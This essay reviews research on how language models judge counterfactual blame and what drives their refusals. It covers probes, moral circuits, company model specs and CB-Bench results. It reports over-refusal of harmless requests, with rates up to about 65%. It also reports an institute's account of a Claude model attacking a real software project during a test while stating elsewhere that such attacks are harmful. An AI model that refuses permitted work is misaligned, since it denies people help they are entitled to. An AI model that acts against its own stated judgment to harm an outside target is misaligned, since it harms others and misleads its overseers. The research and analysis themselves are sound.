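The death of Anna's uncle did not depend on her poison, because Ben was standing by. But if she could have warned her uncle about both Ben and the poison, she could have prevented his death, so there is controllability without dependence. An outcome can also depend on something a person could not control. If a woman faints without warning and knocks over a ladder, the painter's fall depends on her fall, although she could not have prevented it.

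A probe for controllability could therefore work perfectly without detecting whether a backup made someone's act unnecessary. The probe may also partly learn to recognise roles, because each character's role determines whether they could have prevented the harm in the benchmark's constructed stories where nobody supervises or commands anyone else. Those stories supply 73% of the constructed questions.

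### Moral content or moral words

A probe may also be detecting the question's vocabulary. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe to tell whether a question asked about a rule or about consequences. It correctly classified all the questions that used familiar templates but only 59.4% of 32 newly worded ones. A simple keyword search scored 75.0% on the new questions. Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction still changed the model's moral judgments, so a direction can affect answers even when it poorly identifies the concept it is labeled with.

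In November 2026, Liga, Yu and Magnini studied the same problem in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. A component that changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to the moral content, to the model's judging conduct by some norm, or just to the word "morally". The researchers distinguished between these explanations using 227 pairs of short phrases, whose categories five human annotators had checked.

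| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Another norm, here prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

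The other norms included etiquette, aesthetics and standards of evidence. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is". The models then completed the sentence, and the researchers measured how much more the models favoured words such as "good" over words such as "wrong" for the better version than for the worse one.

They studied attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words into the current position. They had already used a separate set of moral pairs to identify ten heads in each model that seemed to be involved in moral judgment. They then copied each head's output from the better version of a new pair into the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. A head's share is the size of its effect divided by the total for all heads.

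If the ten heads specialised in morality, their share should be larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads also seem to respond to more than the word itself, since without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. The evidence therefore fits a general evaluation mechanism that also serves moral judgments.

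Replacing the heads' output with its average weakened the models' preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, the same change removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while changing random heads removed 1% to 3%.

Features are patterns that a separate algorithm picks out of the hidden state. Those that had seemed moral, however, responded mostly to the cue word. When the sentence ended in "morally", they were 70% to 99% as active for descriptive phrases, such as the one about the harvest, as for moral ones. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its level with the word. These features captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions, so they cannot show that the models lack moral information.

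When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models chose the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues removed information about the moral category from eight models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, and other preferences fell less or not at all.

### Signs of the outcome

Liga and colleagues also ran a test closer to harm, using pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody's conduct is in question. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share for these pairs as for those about norms. These heads may therefore help to register how well things go for someone, whether or not anyone is responsible. A model would need this information whether it followed the outcome rule or compared the outcome with an alternative.

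In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) found that whether an outcome is good or bad can affect how models judge intent. In their stories, an agent knows that an act will have a side effect but does not care about it. Fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma rated harmful side effects as more intentional than beneficial ones, as people do. The versions without fine-tuning showed a much smaller difference.

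Copying the hidden state of one critical layer from the original version into the fine-tuned one removed the effect. The cause may still lie partly or wholly in earlier layers, because a hidden state depends on all the layers before it, so the copy also discards the effects of fine-tuning on those layers. The stories also did not vary whether the side effect would have happened anyway.

### A probe for dependence

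Neither the study of blame nor the study of moral components varies preemption, overdetermination or double prevention. Their results show that some models represent mental states, duties and evaluations, but they don't show whether those models represent that a harm was inevitable. A direct test would need stories that have the same death but differ in one detail that determines whether the death depended on the agent.

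| Agent | Detail that changes | Did the death depend on the act? | Was the act an actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben's vial holds poison | No | Yes |
| Anna | Ben's vial holds water | Yes | Yes |
| Erik | Fay's bullet is enough to kill | No | Yes, as part of a cause |
| Erik | Fay's gun fires a blank | Yes | Yes |
| Hugh | The lifeguard would have arrived in time | Yes | Yes, but disputed |
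| Hugh | The lifeguard was too far away | No | No |

Researchers could train a probe on Anna's and Erik's stories to detect whether the death depended on the agent's act, then test it on Hugh's. Somebody dies in every version, so a probe that detected only the outcome would do no better than chance. A probe could succeed in training by detecting whether the other person's weapon works, since a working weapon makes the agent's act unnecessary for the death. That shortcut would fail on Hugh's story, where a lifeguard who can reach the man makes Hugh's act necessary for the death. The stories should avoid phrases such as "would have died anyway", and the probe should outperform a classifier given only the text.

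If the probe passed, researchers could copy the hidden state from the version with Ben's poison into the version with water. They would then ask the model whether the uncle would have lived without Anna's act and, separately, how much she is to blame. If the first answer changed but the second did not, that would suggest that the model represents whether the death depended on Anna's act but does not use this to assign blame.

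Even so, the model might be responding to causation rather than following the outcome rule, because Anna's poison is an actual cause in both versions. Comparing Carla's case with Dan's would separate these explanations, because the two cases differ in causation but not in counterfactual dependence. A second probe could test whether the model represents that difference, and changing the hidden state along the probe's direction could test whether the difference affects the model's judgments of blame.

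## What refusals respond to: wording, outcome or counterfactual impact

A model that judges Anna already knows how her uncle died, but a model that gets a request for information has to respond before any harm has happened. Its decision to refuse could depend on three different things:

- **Wording:** whether the request contains alarming words
- **Possible outcome:** how likely harm is to follow an answer, and how serious it would be
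- **Counterfactual impact:** how much more harm an answer would lead to than a refusal, given what the person could find or do without the model

### Telling the three apart

Probabilities make the difference between possible outcome and counterfactual impact clearer. Let p(answer) be the probability that harm follows if the model answers, p(refusal) the probability that it follows if the model refuses, and S the severity of the harm. Then:

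- expected harm after an answer = p(answer) × S
- counterfactual impact = [p(answer) − p(refusal)] × S

If the person needs the information to do harm and has no other source, the probability of harm after a refusal, p(refusal), is zero, and the impact of answering equals the expected harm. If the information is easy to find with a search, p(refusal) is almost as high as the probability of harm after an answer, p(answer), so the impact is small even when the expected harm is large. Comparing the two probabilities applies the but-for test in advance, with probabilities instead of certainties.

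Wu, Quan and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program (*Read the Scene, Not the Script*, 2025). Models often refuse because of the word "kill". Nobody can get hurt, so the expected harm and the counterfactual impact are both zero. If a model refuses this request but explains how to "stop" the process, the difference must come from the wording.

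Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of someone who asks which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. The question sounds alarming, and a few of the people who ask it may want to hurt somebody. But the information is easy to find online, so an answer gives them little that they could not get anyway.

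The table shows how a model would respond to four requests if it followed only one of the three considerations.

| Request | Follows wording | Follows possible outcome | Follows impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix | Refuses | Refuses, unless it accepts a small risk | Answers |
| A harmful procedure, mildly worded, that is in every library | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
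| A harmful procedure, mildly worded, that nobody has published | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the last two rows distinguish a model that considers counterfactual impact from one that considers wording or outcome, because they differ only in whether the person has another source.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic lists eight considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a potential harm. One is counterfactual impact, such as when a request involves freely available information. The others are the probability of harm, its severity, how many people it affects, whether Claude is its proximate cause, whether the person consented, how responsible Claude is, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Anthropic doesn't assign them numerical weights, so a model could take availability into account and still refuse because the possible harm is severe.

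Claude is a proximate, or direct, cause of harm when it does the harm itself instead of helping a person who then does it. Anthropic compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in. It considers the first locksmith more culpable, though it says being a distant cause of harm is not good either.

The difference in this comparison is that another person's free choice comes between the class and the break-in. The but-for test does not capture this difference, because if the burglar could not have got in without the class, the burglary depended on the teacher as well as the burglar. Richens and colleagues made a similar distinction when they suggested leaving out effects that occur through other people's actions, but Anthropic only reduces the weight of such effects.

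Anthropic rejects wording as a reason in itself to refuse a request, but not outcome or counterfactual impact. In its view, Claude makes a mistake when it judges a request harmful from "superficial features". But a change of wording can also change what a person is asking for. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant if the person asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because that request is more clearly for something harmful.

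Anthropic adds that this hesitation is appropriate even if the person could get the instructions elsewhere, because giving them out readily would not fit Claude's character. That reason does not depend on counterfactual impact. A shopkeeper might have a similar reason for refusing to sell a weapon to an angry customer who could buy one across the street.

Other advice in the constitution concerns the possible outcome. In an example about medication, Claude should be more willing to give information if the business deploying it says Claude is helping intensive-care teams, and should probably decline if the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. The information is equally easy to find in both settings, so availability alone cannot explain the different advice. The settings also differ in who is likely to be asking and what they might do with the answer.

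### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced five underlying values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

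"Foreseeable consequences" could refer to either outcome or counterfactual impact. If a model tells a poisoner what dose is fatal, a death is foreseeable. But if the poisoner would otherwise have looked the dose up in a textbook, it is less clear that the death is a consequence of the model's answer.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares OpenAI's revised Model Spec with the previous version and describes the same red lines and a similar philosophy. The revision adds a note that models should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly, so a model cannot excuse a forbidden action by having another program carry it out. The note does not settle how much responsibility a model has when a user acts on its answer.

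Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same response. Such examples give little guidance for hard cases. If a request sounds alarming, could lead to many deaths and asks for something hard to find, all three support refusing, so the example does not show which should prevail when they conflict.

In the previous version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. A model could give an overview of an illegal drug but not a precise recipe, even in answer to a historical question. The rule depended on the level of detail and the possible harm, and made no exception for recipes that are easy to find.

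The framing of a request can change the answer. OpenAI says a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. It acknowledged that a thief could misuse the advice to the shopkeeper and called this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Like Anthropic's locksmith comparison, this view puts more responsibility on the person who acts last.

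The two answers also overlap. If a thief could learn much the same thing from the shopkeeper's answer, refusing the thief's version prevents little theft. The refusal is better explained by a rule against openly helping someone steal than by an estimate of how much theft it would prevent.

These documents describe how companies want their models to behave. Only tests of the models' behaviour can show whether they actually take availability into account.

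### The case for weighing impact

A refusal prevents harm only if the person cannot easily get equivalent help elsewhere, but it always withholds an answer from people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic therefore tells Claude not to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the response that is best for the whole group.

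Suppose 1,000 people ask about household chemicals and five of them want to hurt somebody. If the model answers, all five get the information. If it refuses, four of them still find it with a short search, so refusing keeps it from only one.

A fair calculation has to treat the other 995 people the same way, because some of them would search too. If 80% of them did, as in the dangerous group, availability would reduce the benefit and harm of answering by the same proportion, so whichever was greater would remain so.

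The availability of information elsewhere becomes a reason to answer when people planning an attack are more likely to keep looking after a refusal than people who are merely curious. If only 199 of the 995 curious users searched elsewhere, refusing would keep the information from one dangerous person and leave 796 others without a useful safety warning. These numbers are invented, but the argument works only if the groups differ in this way or there is a separate reason to give harmless users the benefit of the doubt.

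The calculation is also less reliable for catastrophic harms. If an attack could kill a million people, raising its probability by one in 10,000 adds 100 expected deaths. The harm from a small mistake about what an attacker could find elsewhere would therefore outweigh a great deal of ordinary usefulness. For this reason, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one person in a million could use the answer to harm others.

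### When somebody else would do it

The obvious objection is that "someone else would do it" excuses too much. Anna could say it about Ben. A gangster could also say it after killing a politician he knew a rival was about to kill, but few people would accept that defence.

Among AI companies, the argument can also be circular, supporting whichever situation already exists. Suppose that only two models, from different companies, can explain a dangerous procedure. If both answer, the harm is overdetermined, as it was with Erik and Fay. Neither company would prevent anything by switching to refusal, so both can say that their answers make no difference. If both refuse, a single company could make the explanation available by switching to answering, so both have a strong reason to keep refusing.

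A similar problem arises with a single model, because someone who gets a refusal can ask it again in a new conversation. If the model treats its own future answers as another source, it can dismiss the impact of every answer it gives. Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 users avoids this by treating a response as a policy, so the right comparison is between a world where the model answers this kind of request and one where it does not.

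Calling information "available elsewhere" can also exaggerate how easily somebody could manage without the model. Each step of a procedure might be public, yet an expert might need months to put the steps in order and correct mistakes. A model that does this in a minute has a large counterfactual impact even if it reveals no secret information.

A model can consider impact despite these objections, but impact only measures how much harm a refusal would prevent. It does not determine whether helping would be wrong. If a man tells a model that he wants to poison his uncle and asks for a dose printed in pharmacology textbooks, refusing may prevent little harm, but answering would still mean knowingly helping someone who plans to kill. Anthropic wants Claude to decline when someone has clearly shown an intention to harm others.

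A nurse who asks about the same dose gives no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. The fact that the information is available elsewhere is then a good reason to answer, because the model is not using it to excuse knowingly helping a killer.

### Crossing wording with outcome

To test whether models respond to wording or outcome, Wu and colleagues built CB-Bench, a benchmark of 600 requests. Each request has a background sentence that sounds either mild or alarming and a question whose answer would be either harmless or harmful. GPT-4o generated the requests and the researchers filtered them by hand, leaving 150 groups of four, divided evenly among 15 subtopics.

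The table shows an invented group with the same design.

| | Harmless question | Harmful question |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild background** | I'm planning a chemistry lesson. Which gas makes bread rise? | I'm planning a chemistry lesson. How do I make a poisonous gas? |
| **Alarming background** | I'm reading about a poisoner. Which gas makes bread rise? | I'm reading about a poisoner. How do I make a poisonous gas? |

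Requests are most informative when their wording and outcome conflict. A model over-refuses if it won't explain what makes bread rise because the background mentions a poisoner, and it fails to refuse if it explains how to make a poisonous gas because the background mentions a lesson. Wu and colleagues call both errors "consequence-blindness".

They tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4o judged the responses. In an earlier check on 100 of them, it agreed with human annotators more closely than two other models did. The combined score in the table runs from 0 (best) to 1 and accounts for both errors and for how harmful or unhelpful the responses were.

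| Model | Reasons at length before answering? | Over-refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No | 64.57% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 42.66% | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 18.49% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 26.71% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 38.19% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 8.67% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 5.33% | 0.31 |
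| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 9.33% | 0.31 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 9.33% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 57.45% | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 46.21% | 0.26 |

Across the twelve models, over-refusal rates ranged from about 5% to 65%, and rates of failure to refuse ranged from about 17% to 84%. The six models that over-refused less than 30% of the time all had failure rates above 57%, while the six that over-refused at least 38% of the time all had failure rates of 22% or lower. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from how readily a model refuses, not from how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

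The results also suggest that "blindness" is too strong a word. All 12 models refused the mild but harmful requests more often than the alarming but harmless ones, by about 8 to 42 percentage points and by 24 on average. A model that followed wording alone would have done the reverse. Outcome therefore influenced refusals more than wording did in this comparison, although a model that followed outcome perfectly would have had a difference of 100 points.

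The wording may sometimes be more than a surface cue. Wu and colleagues used the background sentence to convey the user's intent as well as the context. If someone says that they want to hurt a neighbour and then asks a normally harmless question about garden tools, the background is evidence about what could happen next, so a refusal might reflect caution about the outcome.

### Whether reasoning makes over-refusal worse

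Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models score consistently worse than comparable models, mainly because they over-refuse more. For example, the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B had an over-refusal rate of 57.45% and a combined score of 0.32, compared with 38.19% and 0.23 for the Instruct version.

The other results do not support the claim about over-refusal. Four of the six reasoning models over-refused less than 10% of the time, a lower rate than that of any model without extended reasoning. On average, the reasoning models over-refused 23% of the time and the others 40%.

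The reasoning models had a slightly worse average score, 0.31 compared with 0.28. For the four that rarely over-refused, the score was mainly due to failure to refuse. The comparison cannot show that reasoning caused either error, because the models also differ in their other training. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without lengthy reasoning, keeping everything else the same.

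Prompting models to consider consequences had a small effect. Wu and colleagues gave two smaller models prompts that emphasised either safety or consequences, then tested them on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with sensitive words.

| Prompt | Harmless requests answered by Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless requests answered by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added emphasis | 65.6% | 78.6% |
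| Safety | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Consequences | 50.0% | 64.2% |

Models over-refused less often when prompted to think about consequences than when prompted to think about safety, but more often than when the prompt emphasized neither. Prompting a model to look for harm may make it more cautious even when there is none.

Training worked better for Qwen than for Mistral. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 4,000 examples of reasoning about what would follow from an answer. In a separate set of runs, Qwen went from answering 65.6% of harmless XSTest requests to 70.6%, while its compliance with harmful requests on another benchmark fell from 41.0% to 18.6%. Mistral also complied with far fewer harmful requests, but it answered slightly fewer harmless ones, down from 70.7% to 67.9%.

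The text of a refusal often reveals little about its cause. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions to two older open models. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses to ordinary instructions but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

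They interpret this as a sign that refusals depend on little in the request beyond a coarse signal that it is harmful. But a standard reply can follow a careful decision, just as a bank can send the same rejection letter after examining each application. To find out what influenced the decision, researchers have to change the request and see whether the model still refuses.

### Changing only what is available elsewhere

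A model could get a perfect score on CB-Bench while ignoring counterfactual impact, by refusing every harmful question and answering every harmless one, whether or not the information was easy to find. A model that answered a harmful question because the answer is in every library would lose marks, even if its estimate of impact was correct. The benchmark tests whether a model responds to outcome or wording, so it cannot show whether the model considers what would happen if it refused.

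A test of counterfactual impact would keep the wording, the user and the possible harm the same and vary only how available the answer is elsewhere. Adding "anyone can find this online" to the prompt would not be enough, since the claim might be false, and a model might answer because the sentence sounds reassuring.

One solution is to give the model a search tool in a controlled test. In one version, the first search result contains the information the user wants. In the other, the result is equally long and on the same subject but omits that information. To avoid spreading dangerous facts, researchers could use harmless stand-ins, such as the code to a fictional safe.

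If the model answered more often when the information was in the search results, this might be because refusing would achieve little, or because the model is more likely to repeat a fact that is already in its context. A further version of the test could separate these explanations by putting the fact in a file that the model can read but the user cannot. The model would have the same text to copy, but its answer would now make a real difference to the user.

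The test should also vary the user's intention. A model that weighs impact sensibly might give the safe's code to a curious reader when the code is public, but not to someone who has announced a burglary. If public availability made the model equally likely to help both, it would be excusing its help with a burglary on the grounds that the burglar could get the code elsewhere.

### When a judgment does not decide the action

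A model might refuse to answer even if it has written that an answer would make no difference. Research on healthcare decisions gives a reason to expect this kind of mismatch. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total.

In the main stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The models answered questions that researchers had already put to people:

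- Is Patient B responsible for the behaviour?
- Is Patient B responsible for the disease?
- Is Patient B responsible for not getting the kidney?
- Should the kidney go to Patient A, to Patient B, or to one of them at random?

Models and people gave almost the same average responsibility rating for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5. But most people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models usually chose at random and said it would be unfair to decide based on the patient's behaviour.

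Before the allocation question, models without extended reasoning already held Patient B less responsible than people did for the disease and for missing out on the kidney. Models with extended reasoning gave ratings close to people's on both questions. But extended reasoning did not bring the allocations closer to people's, and if anything it made random choices more common. A failure to think the case through therefore probably doesn't explain the random choices.

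A random choice does not necessarily contradict the responsibility ratings. Someone can believe that a patient is responsible for drinking and also that hospitals should not ration treatment by blame. The story's statement that Patient A received the treatment "on the basis of Patient B's negative attribute" might encourage that view. The gap shows that models and people connected responsibility to treatment differently, but it does not show that the models ignored their own principles.

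The kidney stories did not vary whether Patient B would have become ill anyway, so they do not test counterfactual judgment. The allocations were also hypothetical answers to a questionnaire, so they show only that one judgment can fail to predict another. A conflict between a model's stated judgments and its actions would be stronger evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a conflict of that kind in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if they told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. When they asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

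In the kidney stories, a model that declines to punish a patient for drinking may be following a principle of fairness. Carrying out a software attack that the model calls harmful is much harder to defend. In both cases, though, researchers who asked only for the model's judgment would have wrongly predicted its decision. Tests of counterfactual impact should therefore ask a model in one conversation whether a person could find the information elsewhere, and make the actual request in another.
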